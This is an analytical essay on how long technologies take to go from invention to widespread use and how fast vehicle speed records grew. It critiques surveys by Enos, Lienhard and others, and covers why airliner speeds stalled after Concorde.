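Enos picked these cases because their dates were easy to find, and warned that some might be inaccurate. He knew more about his other sample, nine processes for cracking heavy oil into petrol. He reports a mean delay of 12.8 years for them, although the dates in his table give 12.1. The delay depends on which event is chosen as the invention, and Enos calls such choices "quite arbitrary". The first process, which William Burton of Standard Oil introduced in 1913, took 24 years if counted from an English patent of 1889 on cracking oil under pressure, but three if counted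 from Burton's own work around 1910.

These delays cover only what Enos calls the alpha phase, which runs from invention through development to the first commercial plant. The beta phase is the improvement that follows, as firms build larger units, borrow advances from other industries and learn to operate the equipment better. He found that in oil cracking, the beta phase cut costs and expanded output as much as the original innovations had. It ended when a new process replaced the old one.

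Rosenberg, Thompson and Belsley (1978), in *Technological Change and Productivity Growth in the Air Transport Industry*, apply the two phases to airliners. They count the Boeing 247 as the first of a new generation of twin-engined, low-winged metal monoplanes. Later generations introduced pressurised cabins, then jet engines with swept wings, then large turbofans. One of their measures of an airliner's productivity is its speed multiplied by its seats. By this measure, the 247 was less productive than the older Fokker F-32, which TWA had bought for a competing route. The 247 carried ten passengers at 180 miles an hour, or 1,800 seat-miles an hour, while the F-32 carried 30 at 125, or 3,750. The new design did not reach its full potential until the larger DC-3.

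Their account of the jet engine shows why a first version can limit the benefits of a good idea. Propellers lost thrust at high speed, so a wing designed for even higher speeds offered little gain. The jet engine removed that limit, but speed was then limited by the drag of the straight wing, which the first military jets still used. Airlines could not get the full benefit of the engine without the swept wing, which engineers had not yet proposed for this purpose when the first jet engine was conceived.

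### From first sales to widespread use

Bento and Wilson timed what they call the formative phase, the early years in which a technology becomes ready for mass sales. It starts when somebody first produces the technology as a series instead of a one-off, and ends when 2.5 per cent of the potential market has adopted it. The sociologist Everett Rogers called these first adopters "innovators". For American cars, the phase ran from 1888, with Benz's production model, to 1911.

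The average of 22 years depends heavily on the stationary steam engine, which took 85 years. Without it, the mean of the other fifteen technologies is just under 18 years. The seven vehicles average 22 years, as do the nine other technologies, so nothing here suggests that transport is unusually fast or slow.

| Vehicle | Formative phase | Years | Years, with the widest dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steamship | 1811–1830 | 19 | 114 |
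| Steam locomotive | 1825–1846 | 21 | 96 |
| Bicycle | 1861–1886 | 25 | 83 |
| Car | 1888–1911 | 23 | 82 |
| Motorcycle | 1900–1921 | 21 | 71 |
| Electric bicycle | 1970–2005 | 35 | 114 |
| Jet airliner | 1952–1959 | 7 | 40 |

The last column gives the time from the earliest plausible start to the latest plausible end, which averages 75 years across all sixteen technologies. For the car, this period begins with a steam vehicle of 1873 and ends in 1955, when American car makers had installed a tenth of the total engine capacity they would eventually produce. The jet airliner's seven years are counted from the de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner in service. Counting from the first jet flight in 1939 gives twenty years.

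Bento and Wilson found that ready substitutes, which could use existing infrastructure and habits, averaged 17 years, against 31 for technologies that needed new ones. This is a plausible explanation of why some technologies were quicker, but the evidence is thin. Bento and Wilson classified the technologies by their own judgement and used a lenient statistical test, and the slower group has only six members. Without one of the six, the stationary steam engine, that group's average drops to about 20 years and most of the difference disappears.

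War seems to have made a larger difference. The formative phase lasted seven years for jet airliners, 13 for nuclear power and four for fluid catalytic cracking, a refining process. All three drew on programmes from around the Second World War, when governments paid for development and military customers cared little about price.

Gross and colleagues measured a longer period, from the first laboratory test of a prototype to the year when use reached 20 per cent of its peak. The median was 32 years. Development up to the first sale took a median of 18 years, as did the spread of the product afterwards. New technologies for generating electricity were slowest, with a median of 43 years. Consumer products that replaced an existing one took 27 years and entirely new products took 35.5, but only four products were entirely new, and two of those took less than 30 years.

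The car was the slowest of the thirteen, at 69 years, which surprised the researchers. They counted from 1885, put the start of the market at 1908, when Ford began producing the Model T, and got an end date of 1954, long after Americans had begun driving in large numbers. The end date is the year when the number of vehicles passed a fifth of its peak. It is so late for the car because the number of vehicles kept growing and reached 258 million in 2014, the highest figure in the data. A fifth of that is about 52 million. Someone applying the same rule in 1954 would have taken 53 million as the peak and put the end date in the early 1920s, when there were 10.6 million vehicles on the road. The car's end date therefore changes by three decades depending on when the calculation is made.

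Five technologies appear in both surveys.

| Technology | Bento and Wilson (years) | Gross and colleagues (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Car | 23 | 69 |
| Wind power | 15 | 40 |
| Nuclear power | 13 | 39 |
| Mobile phone | 14 | 29 |
| Compact fluorescent lamp | 20 | 32 |

For the last three, the surveys also used different countries. But both studied the car in the United States and wind power in Denmark, and their figures still differ by a factor of about three. The car figures differ because one survey ends the period in 1911 and the other in 1954. The difference for wind power is mostly in the start date, as one survey counts from a test turbine of 1957 and the other from serial production in 1977. Bento and Wilson's data also include a first wind turbine in 1887, and counting from then would give a much longer period than either survey does.

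The disagreement with Enos is larger still. He gives Thomas Newcomen's steam engine six years, from conception in 1705 to first use in 1711. In the later survey, the formative phase of the stationary steam engine begins in 1717 and lasts 85 years. Because the second period begins after the first ends, adding the delays would make more sense than averaging them.

### Poor first versions and rapid improvement

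Rick Korzekwa, drawing on patterns he noticed while working on AI Impacts' search for historical discontinuities, proposes that the first version of a major new technology nearly always has very little practical value (*Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, 2022). The first ship to cross the Atlantic under steam was slower than a fast sailing ship. The earliest equipment for purifying penicillin made too little of the drug for the first patient to survive, and the first laser's spot was too dim to photograph for publication. On the first nonstop transatlantic flight, Alcock and Brown took the shortest reasonable route and crash-landed in Ireland.

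His explanation is that designers who want to do something for the first time sacrifice everything else to that goal. A team that also insisted on practical value would face a harder problem and probably not be first. The clearest exception he knows of is the nuclear bomb. The Manhattan Project needed a usable weapon quickly and had very little fissile material, so its scientists solved many practical problems before they tested anything.

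The five vehicles fit the pattern, but they almost had to, because people attempt a milestone as soon as it looks barely possible, and the first success is therefore usually marginal. The pattern is fairly reliable but less useful than it sounds, because it can't be used to predict how long the period of poor performance will last. Benz's car was on sale within three years, while the helicopter remained close to useless for three decades.

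Korzekwa's second pattern is that progress speeds up after the first version appears, meaning that the doubling time gets shorter. The intensity of the brightest artificial light doubled about every ten years from 1800 to 1945, and every six months for more than fifteen years after the first laser in 1960. Telecommunications capacity, measured as bandwidth multiplied by distance, doubled every six years before optical fibre and every two years afterwards. Conventional explosives gained about 20 per cent in energy per unit of mass in the century before 1945. By 1960, some nuclear weapons had a thousand times the energy density of the first one. He sees the same acceleration in Atlantic crossings as steam replaced sail and aircraft replaced steam.

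There is good reason to expect this, since the first version lacks many easy improvements and a working machine is easier to learn from than a drawing. But some of the early speed comes from starting so low. Robert Goddard's rocket of 1926 rose 41 feet, and the V-2 of October 1942 climbed about 52 miles, which implies that altitude doubled every 16 months. If Goddard's rocket had reached 410 feet, the doubling time would be 21 months, even though engineers in 1942 could do exactly the same things. This effect fades after the first few years, so it can't explain progress that stays fast for decades. Korzekwa himself gives computer hardware as a counterexample, since its performance kept growing smoothly while the underlying technology changed several times.

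He proposes two further patterns. Lesser-known advances often come shortly before a famous one, as intense flash lamps did before the laser. Experts also usually disagree about which method will work until somebody succeeds. Few of the researchers racing to build a laser expected the winning design to work, and doubts about penicillin's chemistry and medical value largely caused a ten-year delay in its development.

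Korzekwa had "not rigorously checked" the patterns, and he put the chance that at least one of them is mostly wrong at about 50 per cent. His examples began as suggestions from the public for possible discontinuities, and the project favoured technologies with clear measures of progress. Dramatic inventions were therefore more likely to be included than gradual ones. The patterns are best treated as hypotheses supported by some good examples.

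### Successes only

A more serious sampling problem is that all the formal surveys cover only successful technologies. Gross and colleagues deliberately left out failed technologies, largely because better data existed for the successful ones. Bento and Wilson included only technologies that had reached the mass market, and they suggest failures as a subject for later research. Enos chose refining processes that had been very profitable. The surveys' averages therefore show how long technologies took when they succeeded, and an investor in air taxis does not yet know whether air taxis will succeed.

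Leaving out unfinished cases also makes recent technologies look quick. A product invented in 1990 that needed more than 28 years would probably be missing from the survey that Gross and colleagues published in 2018. The five products in that survey with invention dates from 1970 onwards took between 20 and 32 years, and they include the fastest, the LCD television. Gross and colleagues noticed that recent products seemed quicker but said they would need a larger sample to be sure. LED lights, one of the five, had not finished, with only 0.6 per cent of the bulbs in British homes in 2016, so their 24 years is a minimum. Bento and Wilson saw no clear trend towards shorter formative phases.

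Hazard models are a standard statistical method for handling unfinished cases. They estimate the chance that a wait will end in the next year, given how long it has already lasted, so they can also use data from a technology whose wait has not ended after 15 years. *Time to get ready* (Bento, Wilson and Anadon, 2018) used such models to study formative phases.

The surveys are also not fully independent of each other. Enos took the dates for 23 of his 35 cases from *The Sources of Invention*, a book of case histories by John Jewkes and two colleagues. Klein (1977), in *From Invention to Commercialization*, reports that fewer than half of 20 major chemical innovations took under ten years from conception to innovation, and those figures also come from Jewkes's case histories.

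### Sales and performance

A technology can be good enough long before it is widespread. Britain's gas-fired power stations are an extreme case. Gross and colleagues put the delay from invention to widespread use of the combined-cycle gas turbine at 46 years, from 1949 to 1995. Manufacturers were already selling large ones in Japan and France in 1970, but much of the delay came from European rules that restricted the use of gas for electricity from 1975 to 1990. Once the restriction ended and Britain opened its electricity market to competition, the turbines spread in five years.

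Incomes can have the same effect. A car cost far more, relative to what people earned, than anything else in that survey, and its market kept growing as the US population grew and became richer. According to the International Energy Agency (IEA), even proven insulation technologies sell slowly when the landlord would pay for them and the tenant would save on heating. The agency's forecasts reflect such obstacles. Axios' *The long road to clean energy innovation* (2020) reports that the IEA estimates new clean technologies will take between 18 and more than 100 years to go from a first prototype to one per cent of the market in the leading country.

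Vehicles can also sell before they perform well, as Benz's early customers found. Market share is therefore an unreliable sign of when a vehicle passed a performance threshold, because it can rise before or after that point.

Enos's end point, the first commercial use or sale, is the easiest to compare with the aeroplane's history, but he counted from a product's conception rather than its first demonstration. From its first demonstration, the aeroplane took 5.6 years to reach a military sale and 15.5 years to reach lasting passenger services. Nine of Enos's 35 innovations were quicker than the first figure and only six were slower than the second, so on these figures the aeroplane was fairly ordinary. If George Cayley's glider of 1853 counts as the aeroplane's conception, the first sale took 56 years, and only the fluorescent lamp took longer.

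The headline delays in the four surveys don't include how well a device worked at the start or how much it had to improve, so the dates alone aren't enough to calculate the rate of improvement.

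## Two centuries of speed records and the growth rates they give

A list of speed records gives a performance figure for every date, so the improvement rates that the surveys of delays leave out can be calculated from it. In *The Rate of Technological Improvement before and after the 1830s*, Lienhard (1979) used such lists to ask whether technology had always improved at the same pace. His longest series, on the accuracy of clocks, starts in the Middle Ages.

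### Thirty years as a unit

Lienhard assumed that engineers and the public get used to a certain percentage of improvement in each kind of device, and that in one generation they will neither demand nor absorb more. His generation was an engineer's inventive working life, from the mid or late twenties to the mid or late fifties, or about 30 years. If the quality of a device grows by a factor n in that time, then

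Q(t) = Q0·n^((t − t0)/30)

where Q0 is the quality in the starting year t0. This is ordinary exponential growth in unusual units. The improvement rate k is ln n divided by 30, and the doubling time is 30 × ln 2/ln n. An n of 2 means a doubling every 30 years, or 2.3 per cent a year. The calculation doesn't depend on the story about generations, because n comes from the data and any other period would give the same k.

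He included only technologies too complex for a few inventions to perfect. The improvement had to be measurable, limited only by ingenuity and supporting technology, and something that engineers wanted. He therefore left out size for its own sake, such as the height of buildings and the length of ships, but kept the depth of wells and the altitude of rockets. He also doubted that anyone cared much about fitting more people into one vehicle, which seems odd in the case of airliners.

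Two further rules determine where a series ends. A technology is "complete" when invention can no longer improve it indefinitely, as when the efficiency of steam power neared its physical limits. It is "replaced" when a new development changes the character of the device, as electrical timekeeping did to the mechanical clock.

Both rules are sensible, but together they make the claim of steady exponential growth hard to refute. An analyst can call a technology complete when its growth slows and replaced when growth jumps, so much of the remaining data will look exponential. Lienhard also applied the rules unevenly. He treated orbital spacecraft as a replacement for earlier ways of gaining height, but he kept steam carriages, trains and a jet car in one land-speed series, and airships, propeller aeroplanes and rocket planes in one air-speed series.

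### The rates for vehicles

The table converts his values of n into yearly gains and doubling times.

| Series | Years covered | n | Yearly gain | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed on land | 1803–1965 | 1.86 | 2.1% | 33 |
| Speed in the air | 1884–1967 | 10.1 | 8.0% | 9 |
| Height of liquid-fuel rockets | 1932–1957 | 807 | 25% | 3 |
| Height reached by people | 1923–1957 | 2.64 | 3.3% | 21 |
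| Depth reached in diving vehicles | 1865–1960 | 3.46 | 4.2% | 17 |

At these rates, a tenfold gain in speed takes 30 years in the air and 111 on land. The earliest land vehicle on Lienhard's list, William Murdoch's steam carriage of 1784, went 6 to 8 miles an hour, and the last, Craig Breedlove's jet car of 1965, reached 614. Aircraft overtook land vehicles soon after the First World War, but the land record kept growing at its old rate. Lienhard took this as a sign that people still wanted to go faster on the ground for its own sake.

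The altitude figures are less reliable. Balloonists in Paris reached 9,000 feet in December 1783, and according to Lienhard, fliers could go little higher until they had breathing equipment in the twentieth century. He therefore gives the growth rate for 1923 to 1957, when the record would have tripled at that rate. But his summary table applies the same rate to the period from 1792 to 1961, which would mean a 237-fold rise.

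Lienhard also gives two start dates for the rocket series, 1932 and 1926, the year of Robert Goddard's first flight. Only 1932 fits his rate. If the record had doubled every 3.1 years from Goddard's first flight, it would have been only about 1,650 feet in October 1942, when the V-2 reached 52 miles. Between those two flights, the record doubled every 16 months on average. Lienhard's doubling time is more than twice as long because his series starts after the easy early gains and continues to 1957.

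### The break in the 1830s

Lienhard collected fourteen technologies in all and compared each one's growth rate with the date it began. His measure was the time constant, the number of years a quality takes to grow by a factor of e, or about 2.72. For the four technologies that began before the 1830s (clocks, steam power, human flight by altitude, and land transport), it ranged from 31 to 49 years. Later technologies improved faster the later they began. The line he fitted is

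τ = 40·exp(−(s − 1832)/35.8)

where τ is the time constant and s is the year the technology began, from 1832 onwards. By this formula, starting 25 years later halves the time constant.

Lienhard found that after 1832 only new technologies improved faster, while established ones kept the rates they had started with. Land transport had an n of 1.86 before the 1830s and, by his reckoning, the same n in 1965.

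Lienhard's explanation is that technological progress began to drive further progress. Industrial research laboratories appeared in the nineteenth century, the number of professional engineers and scientists grew, and people who saw devices improving quickly came to expect still faster improvement. He took much of this from the historian Donald Cardwell and from Alfred North Whitehead, who called the method of invention the century's greatest invention. But the railways had access to laboratories and engineers too, so old technologies should also have improved faster. Lienhard answers that expectations about a device become fixed early and society then tolerates no faster improvement. He offers no direct evidence of this, and says that historians would need to study what engineers wrote at the time.

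The break is based on little data. Four early technologies are too few to establish that rates were constant for centuries, especially when their time constants differ by more than half. Most of the fastest later technologies are electronic or electrical, including radio, computers and printed circuits, so the formula may partly reflect the difference between electronics and machinery. Vehicles show the same pattern, with rockets improving faster than aircraft and aircraft faster than land transport, but there are only a handful of series to compare.

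The formula also does badly as a forecast. For a technology that began in 1903, it gives a doubling time of just under four years, while Lienhard measured nine years for air speed. He reduced this gap by starting the series with airships. He wrote that devices invented in 1979 should improve by a factor of 5 million every decade. For the electric multicopter, which first carried a person in 2011, the formula implies a doubling every ten weeks and an improvement of more than a thousand trillion times by 2021, which is far more than air taxis improved in any respect.

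*Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* examines six series on storing, transmitting and processing information, five of them going back to the nineteenth century. Its statistical tests reject a constant exponential rate in all six, while growth with ever shorter doubling times fits. This appears to conflict with Lienhard's claim that an established rate never changes, but does not refute it, because each series combines several technologies and he would count the changes between them as replacements. Speed records are a better test, since he put all the vehicles in one line.

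### Straight lines through the land record

AI Impacts usually treats speed records as linear trends. *Discontinuous progress investigation* explains that when a trend is roughly flat and then steepens, the group decides whether to call it exponential growth or two periods of linear growth. AI Impacts then takes the average gain between the first and last records of a period instead of fitting a line through all of them, so the result depends heavily on the choice of those two records.

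AI Impacts' *Historic trends in land speed records* finds that the land speed record was rising by 1.8 miles an hour a year just before the second jet-propelled car in 1964, and by 164 a year from then until the end of 1965. Until 1963 every record car had driven its wheels, so the tyres' grip limited the force that could drive the car forward, whereas a jet engine pushes the car directly. Michigan Public (2024) reports that Breedlove's three-wheeled jet car reached 407 miles an hour in 1963, beating a record that had stood for 16 years. Walt and Art Arfons raised the record to 413 and then 434 in October 1964. Breedlove passed 500 within two weeks and reached 601 in November 1965.

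| Record on land | Speed (mph) | Gain per year since previous row (mph) | Doubling time since previous row (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 1898 | 39 | – | – |
| January 1906 | 128 | 12 | 4 |
| March 1927 | 204 | 4 | 31 |
| August 1939 | 368 | 13 | 15 |
| August 1963 | 407 | 1.6 | 163 |
| November 1965 | 601 | 85 | 4 |
| October 1997 | 763 | 5 | 92 |

The figure of 164 in AI Impacts' comparison covers only the thirteen months from October 1964, when two rival teams were spending heavily to beat each other. It falls to 85 if the period starts with Breedlove's 1963 record.

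Lienhard's constant rate fits the record surprisingly well over a longer period, though it is far from these figures. The record was 394 miles an hour in September 1947. Growth of 2.1 per cent a year would have raised it to 574 by November 1965, when it was actually 601. The jet cars' rapid gains roughly made up for the years in which nobody broke the record. Lienhard could not have seen this pattern, because his list has no land vehicle between 1935 and 1965.

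The choice of growth rate greatly changes the date predicted for a given speed. In 1963, a forecaster who expected the record to rise by 1.8 miles an hour a year would have predicted a 600-mile-an-hour car in about 2070. Lienhard's rate would have given 1982, but a car reached that speed only a little over two years after 1963.

The long-run rate for land transport also depends on combining trains and cars in one series. Trains held the land record through most of the nineteenth century, and one reached 131 miles an hour in 1903, when the fastest car was still below 90. In a series of cars alone, starting in 1898, speed doubled every 17 years up to 1965, about twice as fast as Lienhard's figure for land transport. His rate also did not last. In *Double in a Lifetime*, a later University of Houston radio talk, Lienhard said that racing cars on the Utah salt flats were still doubling their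 speed every 30 years. At that pace the record would have been well above 1,200 miles an hour in 1997, but it was 763.

### Two forecasts for the air record

The official air-speed record changed pace almost as sharply. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in flight airspeed records* puts its growth at 16 mph a year up to 1955 and 129 mph a year from then until 1965. The change came with the Fairey Delta 2, a British research jet that reached 1,132 mph in March 1956, 310 mph faster than the previous record. Without that jump, growth from the Fairey's record to 1965 was 103 mph a year.

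The next table gives the official record at intervals of about a decade. It starts with the 1903 Flyer's speed through the air, which was not an official record.

| Record in the air | Speed (mph) | Gain per year since previous row (mph) | Doubling time since previous row (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 1903 | 34 | – | – |
| September 1913 | 127 | 9 | 5 |
| November 1923 | 267 | 14 | 9 |
| October 1934 | 441 | 16 | 15 |
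| November 1945 | 606 | 15 | 24 |
| August 1955 | 822 | 22 | 22 |
| May 1965 | 2,070 | 129 | 7 |
| July 1976 | 2,193 | 11 | 135 |

Up to 1955, a straight line fits this record better than an exponential. The yearly gain stayed between 9 and 22 miles an hour, while the doubling time rose from five years to more than twenty. In November 1923 the record was 267 miles an hour. A straight line from the first speed to the 1955 record gives 337 for that date, and an exponential gives 116.

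A forecaster in August 1955 would therefore have had good reason to choose the straight line. The forecasts below use only the 1903 and 1955 figures, joined by either a straight line or an exponential.

| Forecast made in August 1955 | May 1965 (mph) | July 1976 (mph) | Reaches 2,000 mph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line from 34 mph | 970 | 1,140 | 2032 |
| Exponential from 34 mph | 1,490 | 2,990 | 1970 |
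| Exponential from 6.8 mph | 2,020 | 5,730 | 1965 |
| What happened | 2,070 | 2,193 | 1965 |

The straight line's date for reaching 2,000 miles an hour is off by 67 years, although the line fitted the earlier records better. The exponential curve starting at 34 miles an hour gives a date only about five years late, but its speed for 1976 is more than a third too high because the official record had almost stopped rising.

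The third forecast mistakenly uses 6.8 miles an hour as the speed of the first flight in 1903. Some lists give this figure, but it was Orville Wright's speed over the ground into a strong headwind. Using it raises the straight line's slope by only half a mile an hour a year, but shortens the exponential's doubling time from eleven years to seven and a half. The resulting forecast is almost exactly right for 1965, by luck, and far too high for 1976.

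### Which flights count

Whether the air speed record looks straight or exponential also depends on whether it includes rocket planes. AI Impacts used only official records from a Wikipedia list, which it had not checked. It understood the list to cover crewed aircraft that can take off under their own power, which excludes the American rocket planes of the 1940s and 1950s that a bomber carried into the air and released. Lienhard's list includes them. One, built by Bell, reached 1,612 miles an hour in 1953, when the official record was 755.

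With rocket planes included, the exponential fits the records well. The top speed doubled every nine years on average between the Flyer's 34 miles an hour and the Bell's 1,612. The rate is the same if the period is extended to October 1967, when the X-15 rocket plane flew at 4,520. In this series the Fairey Delta 2 did not set a record, and speeds did not rise unusually fast in the late 1950s. Rocket planes do show how fast a person could fly, but they are a poor guide to practical capability because they carried one pilot and enough fuel for a few minutes.

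Secrecy also distorts the official list. A German Messerschmitt Me 163 reached 624 miles an hour in October 1941, but the official record did not pass that speed until August 1947. On land, the motor-racing authorities refused to accept Breedlove's 407 miles an hour because his car had three wheels and a jet engine that did not drive them. Donald Campbell therefore took the official record at 403 in July 1964, and the governing bodies did not agree on a single list until that December. Lienhard's figure of 614 for Breedlove in 1965 is higher than the official 601, which averages two runs in opposite directions.

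Heller (2017), in *Relativistic Generalization of the Incentive Trap of Interstellar Travel*, mixes vehicle classes much more widely. He asks whether a flight to the stars should be delayed, since a faster craft launched later might arrive first. He draws an exponential curve from a steam locomotive of 1804, moving at about one metre a second, to the space probe Voyager 1, leaving the solar system at 17,000 metres a second in 2015. This gives growth of 4.72 per cent a year, or a doubling every 15 years, compared with the 1.4 per cent assumed in an earlier study. He does not claim that the trend will continue, and he notes that speeds in the historical record jump when new technologies arrive.

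A doubling time calculated from only two points depends heavily on which two are chosen. Voyager has been coasting since it passed its last planet in 1980, and ending the series in that year shortens the doubling time to under 13 years. Keeping the 2015 end date but starting from the 1803 steam carriage on Lienhard's list, which did 17 miles an hour, lengthens it to 19 years. Under Heller's model, waiting is pointless once the journey would take less than the doubling time divided by ln 2. That limit is about 22 years with his figures, 18 with the earlier end date and 27 with the faster carriage.

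## Where vehicle performance stopped rising and where it did not

On 28 July 1976 a US Air Force crew flew a Lockheed SR-71, a two-seat spy plane, at 2,193 miles an hour. Until then, by Lienhard's estimate, speed in the air had grown about tenfold every 30 years. At that rate the record would have passed the speed of a satellite in low orbit, about 17,500 miles an hour, in 2003. It would have reached about 100,000 miles an hour in 2026, four times the speed needed to escape the Earth's gravity.

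No crewed jet has officially flown faster than the record set on 28 July 1976. FAI's *40 Years Ago Today* (2016), a press release from the federation that certifies aviation records, confirmed that the record still stood after four decades. The federation's file, quoted in This Day in Aviation's *28 July 1976*, now lists it as "retired by changes of the sporting code".

Unmanned craft have gone faster. NASA's X-43A reached 6,755 miles an hour in November 2004. A bomber carried it up and a rocket accelerated it before its own engine ran for about ten seconds. Its speed was still far below the trend, which had reached about 19,000 miles an hour by then.

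The next aircraft to challenge the record may be another SR-71. Aviation Week's *NASA Asked Several Former SR-71A Staffers To Help Secret Restart* reports that NASA has quietly launched a project to return one to flight. The aircraft last flew in 1999 and stood on display in California until NASA moved it into a hangar for inspection, according to reports collected by D'Urso and Cenciotti (2026) in *Is An SR-71 Blackbird Returning to Flight 27 Years Later?* The agency has not confirmed any plan to fly it. Altman, Newdick and Rogoway (2026), in *Could NASA's SR-71 Blackbird Be Modified To Reach Mach 4?*, write that the airframe could exceed its known top speed with new engines. Mach 4, or four times the speed of sound, would be about 2,660 miles an hour at the altitude of the 1976 flight. That is 21 per cent faster than the 1976 record, a gain of 0.4 per cent a year over fifty years, and it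 would come from a type that first flew in 1964.

### Drag and heat

The drag on an aircraft is

D = ½·ρ·v²·S·C

where ρ is the density of the air, v the speed, S the wing area and C a coefficient that depends on the aircraft's shape and speed. If nothing else changes, doubling the speed quadruples the drag. The engines then need eight times the power, because they push against four times the force and cover twice the distance every second. Near the speed of sound C also rises sharply, as shock waves form around the aircraft.

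A pilot can reduce drag by climbing into thinner air, and the SR-71 set its record at 80,600 feet. But the wings still have to hold the aircraft up, and they do this less efficiently at supersonic speeds. Concorde, the British-French supersonic airliner, got about seven pounds of lift for each pound of drag when cruising, compared with about 17 for a Boeing 747, so it had to do well over twice as much work against drag to carry the same weight the same distance. Its engines were very efficient at high speed, but they made up for only part of the difference.

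Heat is a separate problem. When air comes to rest against the front of an aircraft, its temperature rises to

T0 = T·(1 + 0.2·M²)

where T is the temperature of the surrounding air in kelvins and M is the Mach number, the speed as a multiple of the speed of sound. The table assumes outside air at −56.5 °C, which is typical of the lower stratosphere.

| Aircraft | Mach number | Temperature of the stopped air (°C) |
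|---|---|---|
| Airbus A380 | 0.85 | −25 |
| Concorde | 2.04 | 124 |
| SR-71, 1976 record | 3.3 | 415 |
| SR-71 with new engines, if it reached Mach 4 | 4.0 | 637 |

Most of the skin stays somewhat cooler than this. Ordinary aluminium alloys weaken if kept for long periods much above Concorde's temperature, which is largely why its designers settled for about Mach 2. For the SR-71, Lockheed used titanium instead. According to *The Case Against Resurrecting the Mach 3 SR-71 Blackbird* (Roblin, 2026), the aircraft's skin was 85 per cent titanium, drilling it broke a bit every 17 holes, and it could be washed only with distilled water.

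The X-15 rocket plane flew at twice Mach 3.3 in 1967, so drag and heat do not set an absolute limit at that speed. They do make each further gain more expensive, and the record stops rising when nobody is willing to pay for the next one. Air forces had paid for faster aircraft since the Second World War, but satellites took over much of the SR-71's work. Roblin argues that drones, which need no cockpit or life support, are now a cheaper way to fly fast.

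### Concorde and the speed of airliners

Airliner speeds stopped rising even earlier than the speed record did. The first successful jets, in the late 1950s, cruised at around Mach 0.8, 40 to 80 per cent faster than the piston-engined airliners they replaced (Peeters, Middel and Hoolhorst, 2005, *Fuel efficiency of commercial aircraft*). The A380, among the fastest airliners of the following half-century, cruises at Mach 0.85.

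The economist Saifedean Ammous makes the fullest argument that aviation has stagnated in *Slowdown* (2017). He points out that until the 1970s, passengers could usually fly at a record speed two or three decades after a pilot first reached it. By this rule, the 2,070 miles an hour that a Lockheed jet reached in 1965 should have been available to passengers by 1995 at the latest.

Supersonic flight reached airline passengers but never became common. The American pilot Chuck Yeager broke the sound barrier in October 1947, and Concorde began carrying passengers in January 1976, a little over 28 years later. Boeing was confident that supersonic airliners would draw passengers away from the 747, so it gave the plane an upper deck to let airlines convert it to carry cargo. By 1969 airlines had placed 122 orders for Boeing's supersonic design, the 2707, but Congress ended funding for the 2707 in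 1971, before Boeing had finished a prototype. The Soviet Tupolev Tu-144 made only 55 passenger flights. British Airways and Air France each flew seven Concordes until 2003, and no other airline bought one.

Fuel was one reason. Concorde carried about 100 people and burned roughly three times as much fuel per seat as a 747. Its designers started work when fuel was cheap. Gordon (1990), in *Commercial Aircraft*, found that the price US airlines paid for fuel rose by 1.7 per cent a year from 1947 to 1972, and by 23 to 24 per cent a year over the next decade. By 1982 fuel made up between 38 and 57 per cent of operating expenses for the fourteen main types of airliner in the United States.

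Noise would have been an obstacle even if fuel had been free. An aircraft flying faster than sound creates a shock wave that people below hear as a boom. In 1973 the United States banned civil aircraft from exceeding the speed of sound over land. Concorde could not use its speed between New York and Los Angeles, and it lacked the range to cross the Pacific without stopping, so the Atlantic was its only large market. Because the rule limited speed instead of noise, manufacturers had little reason to develop an aircraft with a quieter boom.

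Demand for the speed is harder to establish. Ammous argues that it was strong, citing more than 100 orders for Concorde and an offer by the airline Virgin to buy the whole fleet in 2003. But most of the early orders were options, which airlines could drop cheaply, and Pan American and TWA dropped theirs in January 1973. Virgin made its offer after the two original owners had given up. A Concorde had crashed near Paris in July 2000, killing 113 people, and business travel had fallen after the attacks of September 2001. Airbus had then said it would no longer support the aircraft's maintenance.

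Rosenberg and colleagues measured airliner productivity by multiplying speed by seats, and this measure shows why airlines preferred the 747. Concorde, with 100 seats and a speed of 1,350 miles an hour, produced 135,000 seat-miles an hour. An early 747, with about 366 seats and a speed of 560 miles an hour, produced about 205,000 and used much less fuel per seat.

The first jets were both faster and cheaper to run than piston aircraft. According to Gordon, they roughly halved travel times, produced more seat-miles per crew hour, and flew at least twice as long between overhauls. Airlines could therefore save money by buying jets even if passengers placed no value on their time, whereas Concorde passengers had to pay for the extra speed.

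As of late 2026, no airline flies passengers faster than sound. The American company Boom took its one-seat XB-1 test aircraft past Mach 1 in January 2025. The company plans an airliner for 60 to 80 passengers that would cruise at Mach 1.7, slower than Concorde. NASA's X-59, a research aircraft shaped to soften the sonic boom to a thump, first flew in October 2025. In June 2025 the US president ordered the country's aviation regulator to repeal the ban on supersonic flight over land. Repeal would open more routes but would not reduce the fuel that supersonic flight uses.

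### Fuel burned per seat

Airliners improved on other measures while their speed stayed the same. In 1999 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, reported that new aircraft burned 70 per cent less fuel per seat than early jets. The aviation industry has often quoted this figure to show its progress since 1960.

Peeters and colleagues, working for the environmental group Transport & Environment, traced the figure to a graph that the engine maker Rolls-Royce had supplied for a 1996 conference. They could not find out what flight distances or seating the graph was based on. It started with the de Havilland Comet 4, a jet that burned an unusual amount of fuel and that few airlines flew. When they started with the Boeing 707, the first jet to sell widely, they found a fall of 55 per cent.

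Their larger objection was that any series starting in 1960 begins just after a sharp rise in fuel use. They compared aircraft at each one's longest range with a full load, assuming it burned all the fuel it could carry on that flight. The table applies this method to the weights, ranges and maximum seat numbers they list.

| Airliner | Introduced | Engines | Energy per seat-kilometre (megajoules) |
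|---|---|---|---|
| Lockheed L-1049H | 1953 | Piston | 1.30 |
| Douglas DC-7C | 1956 | Piston | 1.00 |
| Lockheed L-1649A | 1956 | Piston | 0.90 |
| Boeing 707-320 | 1959 | Jet | 2.19 |
| Boeing 707-120B | 1961 | Jet | 1.92 |
| Airbus A330-300 | 1995 | Jet | 0.85 |
| Boeing 777-200 | 1995 | Jet | 0.90 |
| Boeing 737-800 | 2002 | Jet | 0.98 |

Peeters and colleagues conclude that the last piston airliners used at most half as much fuel per seat as the first jets. The table supports this for the two aircraft of 1956 but not for the L-1049H, which used 59 to 68 per cent as much energy as the 707s. However, the method probably overstates fuel use for all the piston aircraft, because it counts reserve fuel as burned and they often carried enough for three extra hours. By this measure, jets took about four decades to match the propeller aircraft of 1956, and they have since become more efficient.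 The Boeing 787, which entered service in 2011, burns about a fifth less fuel than the jet it was designed to replace.

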